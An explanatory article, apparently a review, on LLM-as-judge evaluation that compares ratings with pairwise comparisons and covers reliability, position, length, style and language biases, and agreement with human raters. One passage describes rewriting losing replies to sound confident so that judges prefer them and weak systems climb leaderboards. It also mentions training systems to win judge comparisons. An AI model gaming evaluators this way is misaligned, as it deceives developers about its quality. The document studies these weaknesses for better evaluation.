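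Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their verdicts and found a case where ratings and comparisons picked different winners. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on its length and wording, and both replies broke the rules. People who rated the replies separately focused on the broken rules, giving the first reply 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three people who compared the replies preferred the second. One of them thought it had managed to make a riddle, while the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

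A few chosen examples can't show how common this is, and different people again did the rating and the comparing. The effect may not always go in the same direction, since the paper's abstract describes a case in which comparisons favoured accuracy and ratings favoured the denser reply.

Another of their experiments kept the same 1 to 7 scale but had judges rate the two replies while looking at them together. The winners implied by these ratings conflicted with those from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The number of levels on the scale can't explain the difference, since it didn't change. Bansal and colleagues think the judges focused on different qualities when they saw the replies together. But it's hard to say how much of the 58% is noise without knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings would conflict.

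Feng and colleagues offer more direct evidence of what they call situational preference, where an LLM judge's criteria change depending on the replies it is comparing. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of replies to that question. Verdicts that changed when the replies swapped places became 16.1% less common. If the judge had already been applying the same criteria to every pair, writing them down should have made little difference. However, the experiment measured consistency between comparisons, not between comparisons and ratings, and most of the inconsistency remained. The rubric may also have helped by making the judge reason for longer, which reduced inconsistency in a separate test.

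Shifting criteria may not fully explain the conflicts, which were still common when the judge was asked about one quality at a time. *TrustJudge* reports a test with separate questions about factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and comparisons conflicted on 52.20% of pairs, or 41.47% with the improved scores. This evidence isn't decisive, because the test used a different sample of replies, and two replies may often deserve the same score for one quality, which creates more ties. "Helpfulness" also covered several things, including relevance, depth and practical use.

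A better test would have one judge rate and compare the same replies many times, using the same rubric for both methods. If the methods pick different winners because of random error, they should disagree less often as the evaluator averages more runs. If they disagree because the judge focuses on different qualities when rating than when comparing, the judge will keep rating B higher but choosing A in comparisons, however many runs there are. The evaluator then has to decide whether warmth or a direct answer matters more.

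## Which method gives more repeatable results, and which is easier to mislead?

Averaging many runs of one judge reduces its random errors, but another judge might still rank the systems differently. Both LLM judges and human experts tend to agree with each other more when they compare replies than when they rate them. But judges are also easier to mislead when they compare, because a confident tone or a longer answer stands out when two replies appear side by side.

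### Why can't more prompts make up for using one judge?

Suppose one LLM judge gives a lot of weight to warmth, so on every prompt it rates the system that wrote reply A half a point higher than other judges would. Using a thousand prompts gives a precise estimate of this judge's average rating, but that rating is still half a point higher than the other judges'.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand measured how much such differences matter. Nine LLM judges rated replies from 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions) from 0 to 5. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a test of how well systems follow instructions) and a set Anand chose because systems scored differently on it.

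Anand then split the variance of about 350,000 judgements into parts. Some of it comes from hard prompts and strict judges, but these lower every system's score equally and don't affect the ranking. The rest determines how reliable the ranking is:

reliability = S / (S + P/n + J/m + R/(n × m))

Here n is the number of prompts and m is the number of judges. S is the variance between systems, P is how much the differences between systems change from prompt to prompt, J is how much they change from judge to judge, and R is the remaining variation, including random error. A reliability of 1 means that new prompts and judges would give the same differences between systems, and 0.8 is a common minimum.

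More prompts shrink P/n and R/(n × m), but J/m doesn't contain n. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability therefore can't rise above

limit = S / (S + J)

| Prompts from | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate, so the last column is a better guide to current practice. Even there, a single judge can't quite reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, and an evaluator with 30 prompts would need five judges. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they come from only 17 prompts.

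The judging setup also matters. These ratings used one general rubric for all the prompts. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, 1 to 10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding, the limit for MT-Bench rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same eight judges. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3. The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes helped, because Anand made them all at once.

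Human ratings have the same kind of limit. For one quality of news summaries, Anand found that J was 0.07–0.13 times S for LLM judges, 0.34 times S for experts and 0.67 times S for crowd workers. The formula then gives limits of about 0.88–0.93 for LLM judges, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowd workers. These figures come from one dated task that may suit LLM judges unusually well, but they suggest that replacing LLM judges with people wouldn't remove the problem.

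### How much more reliable are comparisons?

For comparisons, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts, in both orders. The limit rose to 0.986, so the judges' disagreements about the systems were about a seventieth as large as the differences between the systems. One judge was enough for a reliability of 0.93.

The result is less certain than it looks, because only 11 systems had complete data and the 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 mini, and a wide range of ability raises reliability by increasing S. Without the 2023 models, the limit was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which reply came first, and the lower end of one interval was 0.824. Anand notes that 0.824 is still higher than the limits for ratings, but this is true only of ratings by all nine judges. Three of the four limits for ratings by the six current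 judges are higher.

The two experiments also used different numbers of systems and judges. Every comparison had the same opponent, which may have made agreement easier. Comparisons are probably more reliable than ratings with a general rubric, but it is unclear how much they improve on ratings with good instructions and current judges.

### Can either method detect the improvements that papers report?

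Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that a test can distinguish from chance:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance is P/n + J/m + R/(n × m). With one judge, one run and all 80 MT-Bench prompts, the result is 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points. Across 60 published rating improvements on various tests, the median was 0.28. Of these, between 60% and 73% were too small to detect by the standards of Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval 2, but Anand treats these shares as upper bounds because most of the improvements came from other tests.

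Comparisons were no better than ratings at detecting small differences. With one judge and 500 prompts, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 10.1 percentage points. The median of 53 published improvements was 7.0 points, and 37 of them (70%) were too small to detect.

It may seem odd that a method with a reliability limit of 0.986 misses most improvements. But reliability compares the judges' disagreements with the differences between systems, and the win rates in this experiment ranged from 10% to 87%. Anand estimated J at 0.0011 for comparisons, which implies that even with unlimited prompts, one judge can't detect a difference smaller than

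1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092

or about 9 percentage points. A single judge can therefore separate a strong system from a weak one very reliably and still be little help in choosing between two similar ones.

These thresholds are for checking whether other judges would find the same difference. A gain below them may reflect a real preference of the judge the researchers used. But papers usually present such a gain as an improvement in the system, and it might not be one if another judge disagreed.

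### Do people agree more when they compare?

The best evidence about human judges comes from a study of art, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including composition and overall quality. After a two-day break, each specialist compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria, with ties allowed.

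The specialists' rankings were more alike when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the rankings from comparisons used far more data, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and got only one rating per specialist and criterion.

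A fairer test converts the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs. In this test, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five specialists gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when they compared and 28.7% when they rated. Comparisons tended to have a larger advantage on more subjective criteria, such as the mood of a painting, which suggests that they might also help with qualities such as empathy.

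Judging conversations is different, though, because a rater has to read two conversations and remember the first while judging the second, whereas a specialist can look back and forth between two paintings. The specialists had also rated every painting before they began comparing them, and this familiarity may have helped them agree.

The comparisons took 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7. An evaluator who used ratings could spend some of the time saved on more raters. Three specialists' ratings took about 1.4 hours and had a correlation of 0.910 with the whole panel's ratings. One specialist's comparisons took about 7 hours and had a correlation of 0.860 with the panel's comparisons. This test favors the ratings, since three specialists make up more of a five-person panel than one does, but it suggests that adding raters can be the faster way to get a stable ranking.

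Zhao, Lin and colleagues needed both methods. The comparisons ranked the paintings but did not place them on a scale, so the researchers used paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on as fixed points at levels 2, 3 and 4, and placed the other paintings around them.

### Are comparisons easier to mislead?

Suppose reply B lost to reply A, and someone then rewrites B, keeping the same advice but beginning with "Text first. There is no question about it." A judge who cares about the advice should still prefer A.

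Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models as judges. The judges first compared and rated pairs of replies from MT-Bench. A language model then rewrote the losing replies to sound more confident, more polite, or wordier and more learned, with instructions to keep the content unchanged, including any mistakes. The rewritten replies beat the former winners in about 35% of comparisons, but received higher ratings than the winners in only about 9% of cases. The three kinds of rewriting were about equally effective.

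In a second experiment, the judges had to consider only whether replies followed formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A program had confirmed that both replies followed all the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. The table shows the results of both experiments:

| Judge | Verdict changed, comparisons | Verdict changed, ratings | Equal replies tied, comparisons | Equal replies tied, ratings |
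|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The first experiment doesn't prove that the comparisons were wrong, because a clearer or more polite version of a reply may really be better, and nobody checked whether people would have changed their verdicts too. The second experiment is stronger evidence because tone is irrelevant to counting paragraphs. The judges could have called a tie in the comparisons, but they almost never did.

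Because a judge that gave every reply the same rating would also resist misleading features, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the two larger judges could pick out the better reply. The judges had to choose between a reply that followed all three rules and one that broke some of them, and they usually chose correctly with both methods. When the worse reply also sounded confident, ratings stayed about as accurate as before, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that reply had broken only one or two rules.

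The same trick could move a system up a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the replies of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more confident. These models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on ratings.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, show that ratings aren't always more accurate. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one reply follows the instructions and the other looks better but doesn't. For example, when the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence, one reply describes a robot vacuum cleaner and the other lists many uses of AI. The vacuum cleaner is the right choice because the user asked for one example. They also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

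| Judge | LLMBar, ratings | LLMBar, comparisons | MT-Bench, ratings | MT-Bench, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Ratings did better than comparisons on LLMBar's misleading pairs but worse on ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5's comparisons did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs, so the attractive replies were leading it to the wrong choice. For GPT-4o, the two methods differed by only six pairs on LLMBar, and newer judges may show no gap.

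The large gap on MT-Bench probably comes partly from ties between whole-number ratings. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted ratings, which rarely tie, on another 358 ordinary pairs. GPT-4o was right 90.2% of the time with these ratings and 93.9% of the time with comparisons.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations from comparisons that a judge had got wrong. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse reply but chose it anyway. The judge apparently gave the flaw too little weight once it saw the other reply.

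Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each reply separately in writing, then compare the two replies using both assessments. GPT-3.5's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 36.1% to 54.2%. It rose to only 37.6% when the judge saw both replies while writing its assessments, so assessing them separately matters. The benefit was small for GPT-4o (85.9% to 86.2%), and the method lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MT-Bench by about 3 points.

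Which result matters more depends on whether a developer has trained the system to win the judge's comparisons. Without such training, its replies probably resemble those in the ordinary pairs, but with it, they may come to resemble the misleading ones.

### How strong are the biases for position, length and style?

In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when the same reply came second. This is more than the median published improvement of 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always shows the new system first could report a gain that comes entirely from the order. Running each comparison in both orders, or randomising the order, corrects this. Subtracting 8.6 points from every win rate wouldn't, because the effect varied by system and reached 25 points.

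Some newer judges have almost no position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so position bias can differ widely even between models from the same company.

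A judge with a small average bias can still give many unstable verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Norman and colleagues found a bias of 2 points for MiniMax M2.7. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the same model changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the replies swapped places. The two studies used different material, but even a judge with little average bias may need to see the replies in both orders. Ratings avoid this problem, although Xu and colleagues showed that the order of the score levels can affect them.

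The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. But in Anand's ratings, longer replies to the same prompt scored higher, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 on the three public sets of prompts.

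Neither correlation measures bias directly. A longer reply may deserve a higher score because it answers more of the question, and a correlation near zero could hide a bias if the longer replies in the sample happened to be worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a better test, padding replies with harmless, generic text to add length without adding anything useful. The measured bias was 0.547 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for MiniMax, so stronger judges are less affected by padding but not immune to it.

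Evaluators can also reduce the effect through the prompts they choose. In Anand's own set, many prompts specified a format or length, and the correlation between length and score was −0.004.

Formatting also affects judgments. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, which could put systems that use less markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) at a disadvantage. An evaluator who wants to judge the content can first remove the formatting from all replies, but this also hides any formatting that makes a reply easier to read.

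### Does the language of the reply matter?

The language of a reply affects its rating, and comparisons can hide this effect. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had LLM judges and reward models score the same replies in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average rating differed by about half a point on a five-point scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored high, while French and Italian scored low. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher.

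When two Hindi replies each gain half a point, the better one still wins. The judges and reward models usually picked the better reply more than 90% of the time, so a test based only on comparisons wouldn't reveal the shift in scores. But the shift would affect a safety filter with a fixed pass mark. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better reply in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, but with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

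Comparisons have language problems too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate for European languages and least accurate for Swahili and Yoruba. When only one answer was in English, most models favoured it, especially if the question was also in English.

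The ratings were biased towards less common languages in one study, while the comparisons were biased towards English in the other. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less common languages received lower ratings, so the direction of the bias may depend on the judge and the material. An evaluator who uses a pass mark in several languages should therefore check it in each one.

### How can a reliable judge be wrong?

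Comparisons can be both more repeatable and easier to mislead because a measurement can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes the judge, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the first reply is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts are useless because they don't depend on the quality of the replies. Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, with the highest score for repeating its own verdicts (0.992 out of 1) and the strongest position bias.

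Swapping the replies reveals position bias, but a bias that all judges share is harder to find, and it can even raise reliability. Suppose real differences in quality give the systems a variance of 8, and disagreement between judges adds 3. The limit for one judge is

8 / (8 + 3) = 0.73

Now suppose that every judge also likes a confident tone and that some systems sound more confident than others, whatever their quality. This adds 4 to the variance between systems. The judges agree about it, so it doesn't count as error:

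(8 + 4) / (8 + 4 + 3) = 0.80

The ranking has become more reliable but less valid. Something similar may have happened in Anand's ratings, where length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems on the public sets of prompts. Some of that variance may reflect real quality, but the reliability formula doesn't separate quality from length bias. Likewise, the limit of 0.986 for comparisons shows that judges agree on which systems win, but they could agree partly because the same features mislead them.

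More judges and prompts improve reliability faster than validity. On the news summaries, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges' top three systems matched the experts' top three only slightly more often than chance, and the larger panel didn't improve the match.

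Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. They used pairs of replies with trusted verdicts and ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. The formula used earlier for overlapping criteria then gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This describes the amount of independent information and doesn't mean that any three or four of them would do as well as all ten.

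When more accurate judges made mistakes, they were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 pairs on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although they come from different companies. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

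Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Asking the same model again helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, errors in repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax.

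Shared mistakes can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs, an evaluator might treat their votes as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues tried this on many samples of 100 pairs. For one type of question, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when every vote counted separately, but in only 52% when each pair counted once. Counting each pair once corrects the overconfidence but doesn't expose mistakes that all the judges make. To find those, they recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

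## How closely do LLM judges agree with people on subjective qualities?

An LLM judge's ratings of warmth or tact can only be checked against people's judgements, whereas a program can supply trusted answers for sums or unit conversions. People also disagree about these qualities, so a figure for how well the judge agrees with people means little without one for how well people agree with each other.

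### How much of MT-Bench's 85% comes from dropping ties?

The best-known figure is from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their human raters on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons. That figure leaves out ties, including the comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its pick after the answers swapped places. The table shows their results for the first turn, with and without ties:

| Judges | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
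|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comparisons and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4's ratings and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Dropping ties adds 19 percentage points to the first row, but it also makes guessing more successful. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, GPT-4's agreement was

with ties: (66 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 49%

without ties: (85 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 70%

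GPT-4 appears to agree with people much more closely when ties are excluded, even after allowing for chance. But the excluded comparisons probably include many of the closest ones, which matter most to a developer choosing between two similar systems.

Under both rules, GPT-4's comparisons agreed with a person slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. A judge can do this just by giving the most common answer, without having better judgement than people. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

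### What have newer studies found?

Some of the highest agreement comes from narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) tested spoken chatbots on 452 conversations. People wrote a short checklist for the last reply in each conversation, with items such as whether the reply avoids mentioning leather products. Human graders and six LLM judges then marked 1,712 items. Kappa between judge and human ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4-mini.

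Gosai and colleagues report 93% agreement on single items, which still leaves room for error in the final result because a reply passes only if it meets every item on its list. The average list has 3.8 items, so if the errors are independent, the judge marks a whole list correctly about 0.93^3.8 = 76% of the time. Some of these errors won't change the result, since a reply that fails one item fails regardless of the others.

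Agreement was lower on broader yes-or-no questions. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested assistants that look things up with online tools. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, then asks two follow-up questions. Kappa between the LLM judge and people was 0.68 on whether the assistant had fully resolved a request.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) put voice assistants into discussions among three simulated people, who argue about a question and then ask the assistant who is right. Three human raters and GPT-5 judged whether 280 of the assistants' responses were appropriate. The human raters agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.745, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.646.

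Three other studies asked for ratings on a scale. In *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), six people rated 60 customer-service conversations for helpfulness and coherence. In *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 30 recommendations, each based on a user's social-media posts, for fluency, concreteness and coverage (how well the reply addressed the user's interests).

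The third study is closest to the quarrel example. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations. The simulated users became more hostile as each conversation went on and made excuses for their behaviour. Three people and GPT-4o rated 70 of the conversations from 1 to 10 on four qualities.

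In the table, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation with the average human rating, and a dash means that the researchers give no such figure alongside the result:

| Study | Question | Format | Sample | People with each other | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | Does the reply meet this requirement? | Yes/no | 1,712 items | – | kappa 0.765–0.873 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Did the assistant resolve the request? | Yes/no | – | – | kappa 0.68 |
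| Shih and colleagues | Was the response appropriate? | Yes/no | 280 responses | alpha 0.745 | kappa 0.646 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Five qualities, such as relevance | Five levels | – | – | weighted kappa 0.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fluency | 0–5 | 30 replies | alpha 0.79 | ρ 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Concreteness | 0–5 | 30 replies | alpha 0.71 | ρ 0.65 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coverage | 0–5 | 30 replies | alpha 0.65 | ρ 0.58 |
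| Winata and colleagues | Helpfulness | 1–5 | 60 conversations | alpha 0.657 | ρ 0.525 |
| Winata and colleagues | Coherence | 1–5 | 60 conversations | alpha 0.687 | ρ 0.457 |
| Deng and colleagues | Empathy | 1–10 | 70 conversations | ICC 0.720 | ρ 0.652 |
| Deng and colleagues | Respectful tone | 1–10 | 70 conversations | ICC 0.675 | ρ 0.537 |
| Deng and colleagues | Specificity and engagement | 1–10 | 70 conversations | ICC 0.716 | ρ 0.382 |
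| Deng and colleagues | Ethical guidance | 1–10 | 70 conversations | ICC 0.688 | ρ 0.339 |

The statistics in the last column measure different things, so their values can't be compared directly. If a judge gives every reply two points more than people do, its rank correlation with them is 1 because the order is the same, but its weighted kappa is lower because the scores don't match. The ICC (intraclass correlation) in the last four rows describes the average of three people's ratings, while alpha describes how well individuals agree, so an ICC of 0.72 is less impressive than an alpha of 0.72.

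Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. In *ToolTurns*, the judge agreed with people more about whether the assistant had resolved a request than about the quality of the conversation, although weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *SocialPersona*, agreement was lower on coverage than on fluency, both among people and between people and the judge. These results fit the idea that judges do best on questions that leave little room for interpretation.

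Empathy doesn't fit that idea. It seems as subjective as anything in the table, but GPT-4o matched people best on it in the study by Deng and colleagues. GPT-4o matched people worst on ethical guidance, and they suggest this is because people agree less about ethics. Their figures don't support this, because the three people agreed slightly more about ethical guidance (0.688) than about respectful tone (0.675). GPT-4o may have judged guidance by different standards than the people did.

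The choice of sample also affects these figures. Zhang and colleagues picked ten replies that GPT-5.5 had scored low, ten it had scored in the middle and ten it had scored high. Judges agree more easily about very good and very bad replies, so the correlations may be higher than they would be for ordinary replies. The sample in *T1-BENCH* probably had the opposite problem. The LLM judge gave 11 of the 12 assistants an average of at least 4.74 out of 5 for coherence, which left little room to distinguish good conversations from better ones.

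### Would another person have agreed more?

All three rating studies compare the judge with an average of several people's scores. Averaging reduces individual errors, so the average is easier for the judge to match than one rater's scores are for another rater. In *T1-BENCH*, for example, comparing the judge's 0.525 with the people's 0.657 understates the gap.

A fairer test is how well one more person would have matched the same average. Let r be the typical correlation between two people's ratings. The reliability of the average of n people is then

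R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Errors by the extra person and errors in the average both lower the correlation between them, so its expected value is

√(r × R)

For helpfulness in *T1-BENCH*, six people with an r of 0.657 give an R of 0.92, so another person would have a correlation of about √(0.657 × 0.92) = 0.78 with the average. The judge had 0.525. Deng and colleagues report R instead of r, so the first formula has to run backwards. For empathy, an R of 0.720 means an r of only 0.46. The papers don't make this calculation, but it can be done from their figures:

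| Quality | Study | Another person (estimate) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Winata and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | Winata and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | Zhang and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Concreteness | Zhang and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Coverage | Zhang and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Empathy | Deng and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | Deng and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.54 |
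| Specificity and engagement | Deng and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | Deng and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o agreed with people about as closely as another person would have on empathy and respectful tone, but less closely on the other seven qualities. *T1-BENCH* has the largest gaps, possibly because its judge, Gemma 4 26B, was a fairly small open model.

These estimates are rough because they treat alpha as a correlation, but alpha also falls when one rater is stricter than another. The estimates for the first five rows are therefore probably too low, which makes the judge look better by comparison. *T1-BENCH* also describes its calculation in two ways. If the researchers correlated the judge with each person separately and averaged the results, the right comparison would be about 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.69 for coherence, still well above the judge's correlations.

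The samples are small too. With 70 conversations, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.77, so GPT-4o's small lead on empathy could easily be due to chance. With 30 replies, the uncertainty is larger. The *T1-BENCH* gap for coherence is harder to explain by chance, because the upper end of the judge's interval is about 0.64.

### How can 89.5% agreement be worthless?

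High raw agreement is easy to reach when nearly every item deserves the same label. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the transcripts for features such as the use of evidence, leading questions and sycophancy, defined here as supporting the user's opinion without really challenging it. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 38 hand-marked transcripts and tested the judge on another 19. Average agreement across the features was 92.1%, and a second person's marks agreed with the judge's 90.1% of the time.

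Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, though. Suppose the judge marks all 19 test transcripts as sycophantic and a person marks 17. They agree on 17/19, or 89.5%. But a judge that says yes every time would reach that figure without reading anything, so the agreement expected by chance is also 89.5%:

kappa = (0.895 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895) = 0

An average of 92.1% over several features could include a feature like this one. The judge had a kappa of 0 and missed both conversations without sycophancy, but two examples are too few to show whether it can recognise them. An evaluator can fix this by adding more examples of the rarer label and reporting the judge's accuracy on each label separately.

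*ToolTurns* reports a milder, real example. The researchers wrote rules for finding defects in the simulated user's messages, then checked whether the rules favoured the same version of a message as a person did. In the 47 pairs where the rules favoured one version, they matched the person's choice 68.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.23. The rules favoured the revised message in 36 of those pairs, and the person usually did too, so much of the agreement would be expected by chance.

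### Can a judge get the systems right and the replies wrong?

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on which replies the researchers put together. Suppose two systems each write three replies:

| | People's scores | LLM judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| System B | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

The judge's average scores for the two systems, 8 and 3, match people's exactly, and its scores across all six replies have a correlation of 0.81 with people's. But it ranks each system's replies in the reverse of people's order. It would place both systems correctly on a leaderboard, but if used to find system A's weakest reply, it would pick the one people rated highest.

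Real judges show a weaker version of this. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A high overall figure may therefore reflect the range of systems in the test more than the judge's ability. The systems in the study by Deng and colleagues also varied a lot, with averages from 4.3 to 7.8, so some of GPT-4o's correlation with people may come from recognising the weakest chatbot.

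Differences between prompts can have the same effect, because both people and the judge will give high scores to most replies to easy prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the reply with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. An evaluator who wants to know which of two replies better suits the woman in the quarrel example should check how well the judge agrees with people on replies to the same message.

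A judge can also rank systems correctly but use the scale differently from another judge. Deng and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Gemini 2.5 as the judge. Gemini ranked the five chatbots in the same order as GPT-4o, but scored the weakest one's replies 3.4 on average, compared with GPT-4o's 4.3. If the pass mark were 4, that chatbot would pass only with GPT-4o as the judge.

An evaluator can have people score a small sample and use their scores to adjust the judge's other scores, as in Sunkavalli's test with essays. When the judge is too generous only to bad replies, the correction has to vary with the score. Subtracting the same amount from every score helps with pass marks and averages, but it can't correct the ranking of the replies.

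### When can an LLM replace a rater?

None of these statistics has an obvious passing grade. Zhang and colleagues call an alpha of 0.65 "substantial" in their main results, but an appendix to the same paper says that anything below 0.67 is tentative. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the LLM with the people it would replace. Their test asks whether it represents the group about as well as a single member does:

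1. At least three people and the LLM judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how close the LLM and that person each came to the remaining people's judgements.
3. The evaluator counts the share of items on which the LLM was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the LLM. If they were equally close, the item counts for both.
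4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that the LLM saves. It is 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained raters and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this with each person set aside in turn, using a stricter threshold because several tests give more chances for a lucky result. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

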